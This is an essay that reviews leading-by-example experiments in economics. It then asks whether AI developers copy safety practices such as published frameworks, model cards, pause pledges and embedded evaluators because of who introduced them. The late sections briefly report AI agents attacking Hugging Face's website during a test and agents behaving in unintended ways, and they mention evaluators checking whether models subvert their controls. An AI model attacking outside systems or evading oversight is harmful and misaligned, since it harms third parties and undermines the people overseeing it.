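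One possible reason is that people judge a gift by what the giver can afford. If a manager earns three times as much as an employee and gives 300, the employee may feel that 100 is an equal sacrifice. If a coworker on the same salary gives 300, the employee can't justify giving less in this way. This could also help explain why a Bolivian president set a better example than a Chinese manager. Presidents were somewhat wealthier than their neighbours, but they lived in the same small farming communities, and their neighbours had chosen them.

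### Wealth, renown and respectable appearance

People often have to guess how rich a stranger is from the person's appearance. Ebeling, Feldhaus and Fendrich (2017), in *A field experiment on the impact of a prior donor’s social status*, studied such guesses on streetcars in Cologne. They followed a person asking passengers for donations. On some rides they arranged for someone to give first, and they varied how high that donor's social status appeared. Passengers were more likely to give after seeing someone else give, and the effect was stronger if the donor seemed to have high status. Women tended to react more strongly than men to the donor's status.

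The Cologne result is better evidence about followers than the totals from Bolivia. The Bolivian presidents chose how much to give, so their own generosity could explain why their groups did well. In Cologne the researchers decided whether there would be a first donor, so the high-status donor's advantage can't come from a greater willingness to give, which produced most of the gain in Pittsburgh.

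But the Cologne experiment doesn't show what passengers admired. Someone who looks well off may also look educated, or like a person who would spot a fraud. Passengers who doubted a stranger asking for money could take such a person's gift as a sign that the request was genuine. That would again be signalling, which would matter most where people know little about the cause. Passengers also had only a moment to decide and would probably never see the first donor again, whereas employees know roughly what their manager earns and have to keep working with them.

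Being widely known may matter less than fundraisers assume. Watson and colleagues cite evidence that celebrity endorsements have little influence on cooperative behaviour in real life. But an endorsement requires little or no sacrifice from the celebrity, so this evidence doesn't show how people would respond if the same person made a large and visible one.

Karlan and List studied matching grants in a fundraising experiment that named the Gates Foundation as the matching donor. Jack and Recalde distinguish matching from leading by example, where the leader first makes a costly contribution that can't be taken back. A matching donor promises to add money when others give, so people may give because their gift brings in more money for the charity, even if the donor's name means nothing to them. Comparing a famous matching donor with an anonymous one on the same terms can isolate the effect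 of the name, but it doesn't show whether people would copy a gift the famous donor had already made.

A very large first gift can also discourage people from giving. *Reluctant donors and their reactions to social information* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants decided whether to donate and then how much. More of them declined if they learned about a large earlier donation before deciding whether to donate, but those who learned about it only after agreeing to donate gave more. A wealthy leader's gift could have both effects when potential donors can easily decline.

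### Whether the member with the most to give should go first

Wealthy people also have more to contribute, so a group may need their money even if nobody admires or imitates them. *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?* (Corazzini, Cotton and Longo, 2025) tested when a group should ask its richest member to contribute. The "star" had more tokens than the others but was no more skilled or productive.

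In Venice, the researchers divided 360 participants into 90 groups of four, which stayed together for 12 rounds. In each round, the star had 76 tokens and the other three had 48 each. Group members could contribute to any of 12 projects, but a project paid out only if it collected at least 132 tokens. A group could fail by giving too little or by spreading its contributions over too many projects.

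The star and the other members preferred different projects. In some groups, the other three shared one favourite project. In the rest, they had three equally good favourites and no obvious way to choose between them. The star contributed before, after or at the same time as the others. The table shows how often groups funded any project.

| Preferences of the other three | Star contributes at the same time | Star goes first | Star goes last |
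|---|---|---|---|
| Three equally good favourites | 48% | 76% | 63% |
| One shared favourite | 59% | 71% | 79% |

When the other three group members had no single favourite, having the star contribute first raised the success rate by 28 percentage points compared with simultaneous contributions (p = 0.009). The star's contribution showed the others where to put their money, and these groups funded the star's favourite in 60% of rounds and one of the others' favourites in only 16%.

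When the other three agreed on a favourite, they needed that guidance less. Even when the star went first, they funded their own favourite slightly more often than the star's (37% of rounds compared with 31%). If they had just been imitating the star, their agreement should have mattered less.

Corazzini and colleagues conclude that the star should go first in a disorganised group and last in an organised one. The second recommendation is less certain. In organised groups, success was 21 points higher when the star went last than when everyone contributed simultaneously, which is only weakly significant (p = 0.058). It was 8 points higher than when the star went first, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 15 groups in each condition.

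Going last can work in this game because a project needs a fixed total of 132 tokens. Suppose the other three players have put 90 tokens into their favourite project. Each token the star keeps is worth 2 points to the star, so adding the missing 42 means giving up 84 points. Once the project is complete, each player receives 132 points plus a bonus, which for the star is 21 points on this project. The star gains 153 points by giving up 84, and so should finish the project even if entirely selfish. The ordinary public goods game has no such target, and a selfish player who goes last gives nothing.

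The stars didn't use their position to push the cost onto the others. In disorganised groups that succeeded after the star went first, the star contributed about 61 tokens (around 80% of the star's endowment) and each of the others about 31 (around 64% of theirs). These groups succeeded even though followers gave much less than their richer leader, so the gap between the leader's and followers' contributions is a poor measure of a leader's effectiveness when members have different means.

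### Force

A leader may also have status through dominance, which means that others fear the harm he or she could do to them. A dominant leader could raise cooperation by threatening to punish people who contribute little. Followers would then contribute more because they wanted to avoid punishment, not because they were imitating the leader.

In the four-player game with 20 tokens each and m at 0.4, a selfish follower gains 0.6 tokens by keeping a token instead of contributing it. If the leader can credibly threaten to take away one token for every token withheld, the follower does better by contributing everything, whether the leader gives 20 tokens or none. The followers' contributions could therefore be very high even if r, their response to the leader's gift, is zero.

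A dominant leader might not set an example. If all three followers contribute 20 tokens for fear of punishment and the leader gives nothing, the leader ends with 44 tokens and each follower with 24. Each follower still has more than the 20 tokens they would have if nobody contributed, but most of the benefit goes to the leader, whereas followers usually gain most when leaders rely on example. Once the leader can no longer punish anyone, a selfish follower has no reason to keep contributing.

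Experiments meant to measure imitation have to rule out punishment, as Jack and Recalde did by keeping followers' gifts secret. The power to punish can work even without high rank, as it did for the low-status leaders in Eckel, Fatas and Wilson's experiment.

Followers may also accept punishment more readily from someone they have chosen. Jack and Recalde cite an experiment in Uganda by Grossman and Baldassarri in which people participants had elected punished low contributions more effectively. So office, prestige and force can support one another. A good reputation can also reduce the need for force. Watson and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups cooperated more under prosocial leaders than under selfish ones, and those leaders punished less than members did in groups where all members could punish one another.

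In villages it is hard to separate these kinds of status, because the same person may be admired, wealthy and powerful. Jack and Recalde describe an experiment by d'Adda in six villages in rural Colombia, where participants elected leaders and made repeated contributions. The elected leaders were more likely to make large contributions and were less influenced by what others gave. Being elected looks more like prestige than force, since voters grant that status freely, but some may have chosen a person they didn't want to offend.

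If high-status people pay little attention to what others give, a village gains little by asking them last, unless it needs them to complete a project with a fixed cost. Asking them first at least lets everyone else copy them.

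## Whether followers respond to a leader's perceived motives

People who see a village president or a rich donor give first usually form an opinion about why. Cooperative people give more as leaders even when followers know nothing about their character, so a leader's good motives can help a group without anyone noticing them. A separate question is whether followers contribute more in response to the same gift when they think well of the leader's reasons.

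This matters most for leaders with a perceived mission, a public-spirited purpose that observers attribute to a leader or organisation, whether or not it is sincere. Charities and AI companies can both have one. Observers who see a mission behind a leader's gift may conclude that the leader sincerely believes in the cause, belongs to their group, or claims to be morally better than they are. Each conclusion should change their response in a different way.

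### Three readings of the same gift

If a leader in the four-player game gives 15 of her 20 tokens, followers may think she did it because she believes in the project. When they don't know what the project is worth, her belief is evidence that it is worth a lot, so they should give more. But in most laboratory games the experimenter has told everyone exactly what each token pays, so a follower who knows that m is 0.4 learns nothing about the project from the leader's belief in it.

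Sincerity can still matter in such a game if followers want to repay kindness. A selfish leader may also give a lot if she expects followers to give enough in response. Followers who suspect that motive may regard her gift as an investment and feel they owe her nothing. Followers who just match what others give won't care why she gave.

If followers think the leader belongs to their group, they may care more about her earnings, or expect its members to look after one another. Her opinion of the project then matters less to them. A follower from another group could be sure she is sincere and still not feel this loyalty.

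If followers think a leader who gives 15 tokens is claiming to be morally better than they are, giving 5 looks stingy by comparison. They can avoid that comparison by giving more, or by deciding that she is a show-off whose example doesn't count. So we can't tell in advance whether such a claim will raise or lower contributions.

### Believing someone who acts

The best evidence on sincerity comes from a campaign for rooftop solar panels in Connecticut. In *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (2018), Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues asked whether volunteers who promoted the panels persuaded more people if they had bought panels themselves. A public good is "non-normative" if few people contribute to it and few think that others should. Only about 0.3% of American households had solar panels, so nobody risked their reputation by not having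 them.

A credibility-enhancing display is an act that people expect to gain from if they hold a certain belief and to lose from if they don't. The usual example is eating a wild mushroom. Anyone can say the mushroom is safe to eat, but a person who thinks it is poisonous won't eat it, so eating it is much better evidence of what a person believes than recommending it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose residents think there is a 50% chance that a volunteer really believes in solar panels, and that 60% of believers but only 10% of non-believers would install them. Their estimate should then rise to 86% if the volunteer installs panels and fall to 31% if not. A speech that believers and non-believers are equally likely to make should leave the estimate at 50%. Installing panels is weaker evidence of belief if non-believers have another reason to do it. If half of them would install panels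 for the publicity, the estimate should rise only to 55%.

The campaign ran in 56 towns with 1.4 million residents between 2012 and 2015. Each town had a volunteer "ambassador", usually an official or a member of the local clean energy task force. About a third of the ambassadors installed panels through the campaign, and about 19 more households did so in their towns than in the other towns, a difference of 38%. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from 4 to 34 extra households.

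These ambassadors may have been keener to begin with, or their towns may have had better installers, who won over both the ambassador and other residents. To account for this, Kraft-Todd and colleagues used the fact that some ambassadors' houses get too little sun for panels, which has little to do with how keen the owner is. Ambassadors with a suitable house were about 60 percentage points more likely to install panels. Using only the differences in installation that suitability could explain, the researchers estimated that 27 extra households installed panels, with a range from 10 to 45.

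That method works only if an ambassador's roof affects other residents solely through the ambassador's decision. This assumption could fail in a heavily wooded town, where the neighbours' roofs may be shaded too. The simpler estimate held up when the researchers controlled for the number of suitable homes in each town, which makes this less of a worry.

A bigger problem is that the roof comparison can show that the ambassador's purchase mattered, but not why. An ambassador who had bought panels could also tell people how the sign-up worked and what the job had cost. Kraft-Todd and colleagues list such knowledge among the factors the comparison accounts for. But ambassadors gain some of it by buying panels, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of their sincerity.

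### Changing the belief and keeping the act

Three online experiments examined perceived motives more directly. In the first, 200 people read about the campaign and an appeal from an ambassador who either had or hadn't installed solar panels. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to install panels themselves. The average was 5.06 if the ambassador had installed them and 3.97 if not. Participants' opinions of what the ambassador really believed statistically accounted for 97% of the difference, though this kind of calculation can mislead if people who like solar panels also tend to think well of anyone who promotes them.

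The second experiment, with 399 people, changed those opinions directly. Participants imagined overhearing the ambassador speak in confidence, either for or against home solar panels. Their average ratings are below. The two approximate figures are calculated from the paper's other averages, assuming the groups were about equal in size.

| | Ambassador privately believes in solar | Ambassador privately doubts it |
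|---|---|---|
| Ambassador installed panels | about 5.5 | 2.46 |
| Ambassador didn't install panels | 4.89 | about 2.3 |

The ambassador's beliefs mattered far more than whether he had installed panels. People were much readier to follow an ambassador who believed in solar panels but hadn't bought any than one who had bought them but privately thought them a mistake. A dislike of hypocrites doesn't easily explain this, because the ambassador they preferred was recommending something he hadn't done. Installing panels still raised the average rating a little, from 3.60 to 4.00, but the effect in standard deviations was only about a third as large as in the first experiment. This fits the theory, since people who already know what someone believes have less need to infer it from what he does.

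The top row comes close to testing whether followers respond to motives, because the act is the same and only the ambassador's beliefs differ. But those beliefs may not reveal a motive. An ambassador's private doubts about solar panels are also a bad review of the product, which would put off a sensible listener whatever the ambassador's motives. Panels can also save their owner money, and when the researchers measured what participants thought the ambassador believed, they combined benefits to the ambassador and benefits to society in a single scale. So we don't know whether people followed the ambassador for believing that panels help society or for believing that they are a good deal.

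Chai's experiment with messages about the leader's character suggests that followers respond to a leader's motives even in a contribution game where they already know the payoffs. Contributions were higher after a message that the leader was pro-social. But pro-social leaders tend to give more themselves, so the message may not explain all of the difference.

The online experiments also involved no real purchases. About half the participants owned a home or had owned one, and the results were similar when only they were counted, but participants could say they would install panels without paying for them. The field study measured real purchases, but the mechanism there is less certain.

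The third experiment, with 1,206 people, covered four even less common habits: wearing a mask when ill, replacing a lawn with more sustainable ground cover, buying carbon offsets for flights and buying only used goods. Again, an organiser who practised the habit persuaded people better than one who only praised it. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.75 for solar panels in the first experiment. Some of these habits do little for the person who adopts them, so this is some evidence that sincerity helps even when copying the leader is mostly a sacrifice.

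### Leaders from the same group or a rival one

Followers can also infer from a mission whose interests the leader favors. Drouvelis and Nosenzo (2013), in *Group identity and leading by example*, tested this in a contribution game with one leader and two followers. Average contributions were more than 30% higher when all three players shared a group identity than when the experimenters gave nobody an identity. The advantage disappeared when only one follower shared the leader's identity, or when the two followers shared an identity that the leader didn't have.

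If followers gave more only because the leader was of their own kind, a leader with one such follower should have had about half the benefit. Perhaps each follower also needs to trust the other, which is harder in a divided group, or perhaps the benefit was too small for the experiment to detect. The 30% is also an average over all three players, so by itself it doesn't show how much came from followers copying more and how much from leaders giving more.

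When followers shared an identity and the leader was an outsider, contributions were no different from those in groups without any identity. So an outsider's example seems to work about as well as a stranger's, and followers don't hold back just to spite the leader's group. Real rivals will often be less forgiving, because identities created in a laboratory come without past quarrels, and the two sides had no market or territory to fight over.

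Tang, Guo and Shen (2022), in *Revisiting the effects of group identity and information diversity*, ran a similar test with 168 students in Shanghai. They put most of the students into one of two chat groups, whose members earned money together by playing a word game. Each leader then played with three followers. Everyone had 30 yuan per round, and m was 0.5. The table gives average contributions over ten rounds.

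| Leader and followers | Leader gives | Each follower gives |
|---|---|---|
| No group identity | 19.6 | 14.2 |
| Same group, everyone knows | 16.6 | 10.8 |
| Different groups, everyone knows | 14.9 | 11.4 |
| Same group, only followers know | 12.6 | 9.5 |
| Different groups, only followers know | 14.7 | 10.0 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that a shared identity makes followers more willing to cooperate fully with the leader, but the averages do not clearly show this. When everyone knew who was in which group, followers gave 65% as much as a leader from their own group and 77% as much as an outsider. When only the followers knew, the figures were 75% and 68%. Students with no group identity gave the most, whereas Drouvelis and Nosenzo found that a shared identity raised contributions.

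These figures don't show that shared identity does harm, either. Each row comes from a single session of 24 students who changed partners every round, so one session with unusually generous students could produce any of these differences.

Religion is a more serious test because participants already have it before the experiment. In *The Dark Side of Leadership*, Keuschnigg and Schikora (2013) had 432 Hindus and Muslims in India play for high stakes. Religiously mixed groups contributed as much as others when nobody led, but less when there was a leader. Keuschnigg and Schikora attribute this partly to poor leadership and partly to uncertainty about whether followers would reciprocate. If so, followers' refusal to copy a leader of another religion can't explain the whole difference.

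Bhalotra and Clots-Figueras (2021) separated the two by controlling for the leader's actions. They also worked in India, but used a coordination game. Leaders from the religious minority improved coordination and leaders from the majority didn't. Minority leaders were less effective in towns with a history of conflict between the groups. Contact between the groups made both kinds of leader more effective, while affirmative action for minorities reversed the original result. Followers therefore seem to respond to the leader's religion, the history between the groups and how the leader got the job. Rivalry between the groups could do more harm in a contribution game, though, where following the leader costs money.

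### Generous people whom others resent

In the four-player game with m at 0.4, a member who gives all 20 tokens adds 8 tokens to each other member's earnings, so the others would seem to benefit from keeping that person. Yet *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group* (Parks and Stone, 2010) found that people wanted to expel members who gave a lot to a shared good and used little of it. The result surprised Parks and Stone, who had set out to study how groups treat members who abuse the good. Two follow-up studies found the same result and ruled out the explanation that the unselfish member seemed confused or unpredictable.

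In a fourth study, which looked at the reasons, some participants thought the unselfish person was setting an undesirable standard, and others saw a rule breaker. According to WSU News, from Parks's university, participants often complained that the person was making them look bad, but only occasionally suspected ulterior motives.

Some people will even give up points to punish generosity. Newswise's *Big Givers Get Punished for Being Nonconformists, Baylor Study Shows* describes an experiment in which each participant was grouped with five simulated members. Group members gave 50% of their points on average, and the most generous gave 90%. Participants could give up one point to take three from that member. Amy Kraft's *Generosity Can Breed Contempt* puts the number of volunteers at 310. But the most generous member always gave last, so participants had no chance to copy the gift.

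Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008), in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, studied people who refuse on principle to do what everyone else is doing. In one of their procedures, as Reinhart (2017) explains in *Resenting moral rebels*, students looked at three burglary suspects and chose the most likely culprit. The experimenters had written the descriptions so that the evidence pointed to the only black suspect. Each student then read a form supposedly completed by another participant, who had either picked the same man or refused to choose because the task was offensive.

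Students who had already accused the black suspect disliked the person who refused to, but observers who hadn't made a choice themselves did not. Monin and colleagues found that participants who disliked the rebel also tended to believe the rebel would look down on them. The dislike did not appear when participants had first written about a trait or value that was important to them. This suggests that people resent a principled person mainly when the example threatens their good opinion of themselves. Minson and Monin (2012) add in *Do Gooder Derogation* that people care more about seeing themselves as moral than as competent. A leader who gives for moral reasons may therefore annoy followers more than one who is merely good at the game.

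There is reason to expect followers to resent a generous leader less at the start than later on. Monin and colleagues' participants had acted before they met the rebel, so they had something to defend. Followers in a one-round contribution game see the leader's gift before they choose, so they are closer to the people who only watched, and they can avoid the reproach by giving. After several rounds, or in any field where people have long done things another way, followers have past choices to defend, and the same generous act may feel like an accusation. None of these experiments tested this difference with a leader and followers.

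These findings also concern dislike, punishment and the wish to expel, which are different from a refusal to imitate. According to Reinhart, the main questions in the suspect experiment were how much participants wanted to work with the other person, wanted to be friends with them, and respected them. Someone can answer "not at all" to all of these and still behave differently next time. A generous person makes others look bad only if those others feel some pressure to meet that standard of generosity, so resentment and imitation could easily go together. Ratings and behavior also differed in the experiment by Eckel, Gangadharan and colleagues, where followers rated women leaders lower under competitive pay but took their advice about as readily.

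Disliked leaders can still lose influence if followers are free to go elsewhere. Stanford GSB (2017) describes research by Howe and Monin on doctors who advertise their own fitness. Overweight patients tended to avoid these doctors because they expected to be looked down on, although the doctors didn't think less of them. This finding concerns patients' choice of doctor, not whether they copied the doctor's habits. A doctor has little chance to set an example for patients who go elsewhere, but followers in a contribution game can't choose another leader.

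## Whether AI developers copy safety practices because of who introduced them

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, promised to let outside researchers work inside the company and check its safety practices. Sam Altman, the head of its main competitor, OpenAI, promised the same that day. OpenAI might have copied the promise no matter which company had made it first, so this case doesn't show that it did so because Anthropic presents itself as a company with a safety mission.

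To measure the effect of who introduced a practice, we have to compare the same practice introduced by different developers. Suppose a developer would adopt a practice with a probability of 60% if Anthropic introduced it and 45% if Meta did, at the same cost and under the same laws. Who introduced it then makes a difference of 15 percentage points. If the probability is 60% in both cases, it makes no difference who introduced the practice, even though the developer usually copies it. So even a long list of practices that rivals took from Anthropic can't show whether they copied them because Anthropic introduced them.

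Adoption also comes in degrees. A company can endorse a practice, announce that it will adopt it, write it into policy, carry it out, and keep to it when that requires sacrifice. Endorsing a practice requires almost no sacrifice, whereas followers in the laboratory gave up real money to contribute, so the later stages are closer to what the experiments measured.

### What a developer's standing rests on

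A developer can have high standing because its models are good, because researchers want to work there, or because people believe it serves the public. A developer may have only some of these advantages, and they change at different speeds.

Technical standing changes quickly. Soon after Anthropic's promise, Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would find it hard to catch up. But Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* relays a Financial Times report that four new Gemini models have restored Google's standing and compete at the top of industry benchmarks. If developers copied whoever had the best model, they would have to keep switching. They might do this, since players in Watson and colleagues' experiment seemed to copy high earners more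 than the prestigious quiz winner.

Anthropic's perceived mission dates from its founding. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues left OpenAI because they felt its leaders weren't taking safety seriously. He called the years since almost a side-by-side experiment. The comparison is flawed because the two companies differ in staff, products and investors as well as mission.

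*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how rivals come to copy Anthropic, a process Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that all this works better for the leading company but still works to some extent for others.

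He gives no figures, and the people he quotes as evidence are recruits to his own company. Mowshowitz also points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to mention the practice whether or not it determined their choice. Rivals could then overestimate how much the practice helps with recruiting.

Even if Amodei is right, admiration explains little of the copying. A rival that copies a practice to stop losing recruits is protecting itself and needn't think well of Anthropic. In terms of the contribution game, the follower now gives up less by adopting the practice. Anthropic's mission could still matter indirectly, by attracting the recruits.

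### What firms copy from one another

Research on ordinary companies gives some reason to expect that it matters who introduces a practice. Haunschild and Miner (1997), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, studied how companies chose an investment bank to advise them on an acquisition. They found that three things independently influenced the choice: how many other companies used a bank, whether large and successful companies used it, and how well its clients had done. Uncertainty made companies more likely to follow common practice, but it strengthened only some forms of the other two kinds of copying.

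AI developers are quite uncertain about which safety practices work, so they may well look to large and successful firms. But hiring the same bank as a successful company costs little extra and doesn't put a firm at a competitive disadvantage. The study also measured firms' size and success, not their missions.

Developers can also copy a safety practice on paper without following it. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry set up after the Bhopal gas disaster had damaged its reputation. Members of the trade association had to sign up to environmental and safety principles, but the programme had no explicit sanctions for members who ignored them. King and Lenox report that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable firms outside the programme. This doesn't prove that joining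 made any firm worse, but outsiders could clearly learn very little from a signature alone.

### Published safety frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out which dangerous abilities it would test its models for and which safeguards it would need before going further. Anthropic calls this the first policy of its kind. Anthropic's main rivals all published something similar within a year and a half.

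| Developer | First framework | Government summit at about that time | Some differences from Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Bletchley, November 2023 | Rated each model from low to critical in four areas of risk, including persuasion |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | Listed dangerous capability levels but tied them less firmly to particular safeguards |
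| Meta | February 2025 | Paris, February 2025 | Covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and asked whether a model would uniquely enable an attack |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Paris, February 2025 | Relied heavily on benchmark scores; xAI finished it in August 2025, after missing its own deadline |

The order of publication fits the idea that Anthropic led and the others followed, but the dates fit at least as well with the idea that companies were responding to government summits. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. At that summit, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks before the Paris summit, and Meta and xAI did so at about the time it opened. For the earlier Bletchley summit, the British government had asked developers to describe their safety policies. OpenAI announced a week before that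 summit that it was working on such a policy, and published it six weeks after the summit.

Anthropic may still have influenced what the governments asked for. Once one company has adopted a practice, it is harder for others to call that practice impossible, and officials can use the company's document as a model. If so, Anthropic's example affected rivals indirectly, through the government requests they were responding to.

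Anthropic also may not have been the originator. In the policy, it credited ARC Evals, an evaluation group now called METR, with the broader idea of responsible scaling policies. Rivals may therefore have been persuaded by a small nonprofit that was talking to several companies, or by the idea itself, since planning ahead for dangerous abilities has merits that don't depend on who thought of it.

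Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, so a company that has one now may only be obeying the law. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a rival wrote its framework as a voluntary policy or to comply with the law.

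### A practice that started at Google

If developers copy a practice because the company that introduced it seems to have a mission, practices from companies with less of a perceived mission should spread less. A useful comparison is model cards, short documents that describe what an AI model is for, how its developers tested it and where it performs badly. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019), most of them at Google, proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*.

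OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2 the same year. Meta and Anthropic published cards for their language models in 2023, and all three companies later expanded the format into long reports on safety tests. So Anthropic followed others here, and a practice introduced by an advertising company spread to all of that company's main rivals.

Companies complied less consistently when they were in a hurry. Google was the first to publish model cards, but it published the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, some weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card in August.

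Model cards take less work to produce than safety frameworks, are more useful to customers, and are several years older, so we can't attribute the difference in how fast the two spread to Google having introduced one and Anthropic the other. Model cards do show that a practice can reach every major developer even if the company that introduced it isn't known for its safety mission.

### The promise to pause

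The most demanding part of Anthropic's 2023 policy was a promise to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Rivals copied something like it at Seoul, where the 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

OpenAI then loosened its version in April 2025, writing that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind had already written that its adherence might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols.

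Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their own commitments conditional about a year earlier, so if any of the three was copying, it was Anthropic. More likely, all three changed their commitments because a company that pauses alone loses ground to those that carry on. Conditional cooperators in a repeated game similarly cooperate less when others don't match them.

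Companies have slowed down since then, even though no such promise from Anthropic was in force. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI paused training on its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks after its AI agents behaved in unintended ways. In Asianet Newsable's *Zuckerberg counters call to slow AI, says labs have incentive for safety*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg says his company delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security. The companies' own problems explain these costly decisions better than Anthropic's example does.

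### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's promise of September 2026 is a better case to study because its rivals replied so quickly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, while his two further steps needed coordination among companies and between governments.

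Altman called independent evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. He used Amodei's phrase and mentioned him by name, so there's little doubt that Amodei's essay prompted this pledge. The others who replied committed to less. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors and announced a code of conduct for his company's own models.

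Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed in the right direction, but Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) notes that he didn't promise to open his company to evaluators. He referred instead to his own proposal of 14 July for a standards body under federal supervision, to which developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release. Hassabis has a Nobel Prize and at least as much scientific prestige as Amodei. The speed of Altman's reply doesn't show that he would rather follow Amodei than Hassabis, though, because a company can give evaluators a desk on its own, while a standards body needs a government and a whole industry to take part.

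Zuckerberg rejected the call for a general slowdown but described independent evaluators as industry best practice. He said Meta already used them in several areas, so by his account it did not need to copy the practice.

By early December, the five companies had got this far:

| Developer | Reply in September 2026 | Position by 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Made the original pledge | METR's team had been working there with employee-like access since mid-October |
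| OpenAI | Pledged to match it | Had agreed time-limited pilots with outside groups, with narrower access |
| Google DeepMind | Endorsed the direction and proposed an outside body | Google had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December |
| Meta | Said it already used independent evaluators | Had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December |
| xAI | Endorsed the essay in a few words | Its parent company, SpaceX, had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December |

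Anthropic and OpenAI had made the same agreement about auditors. An external auditor might visit once a year and read what the company chooses to provide, so hiring one is a smaller step than giving evaluators the access Amodei proposed.

### How closely OpenAI matched the pledge

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes the terms. Six researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It gave up the right to block METR's reports, though it can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can then tell readers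 what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed up four organisations, each with a defined task:

- Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, would work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they would examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
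- METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce would spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire would study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

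The outside assessors have real access, but less than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

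The publication terms are better than these limits might suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks the partners are credible, but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge.

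So OpenAI matched Anthropic fully in what it announced and partly in what it carried out. Followers in cooperation experiments also tend to give somewhat less than their leader. Anthropic may have fallen short too, since Mowshowitz says in his later essay that AI labs in general haven't delivered fully employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

Anthropic's first named evaluator was also an odd choice to demonstrate independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would pay for the work. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

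We don't yet know whether either company will keep to the practice when an evaluator wants to publish something that could delay a product or help someone suing the company.

### Other reasons to let evaluators in

OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to make the pledge. In July, a large group of its AI agents attacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Amodei gave this incident as one of his two main reasons for writing the essay. OpenAI would have needed to reassure people even if Anthropic had said nothing. Altman also wrote that his company had spent weeks discussing how to pace AI development.

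The incident also strengthened the case for embedded evaluators on merit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development, when only someone inside the company could have noticed it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument doesn't depend on which company acts on it first.

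Researchers had also been calling for outside checks before the incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argued in January for rigorous third-party assessment of leading AI companies. Amodei turned this existing idea into a specific offer that a rival could match in one sentence.

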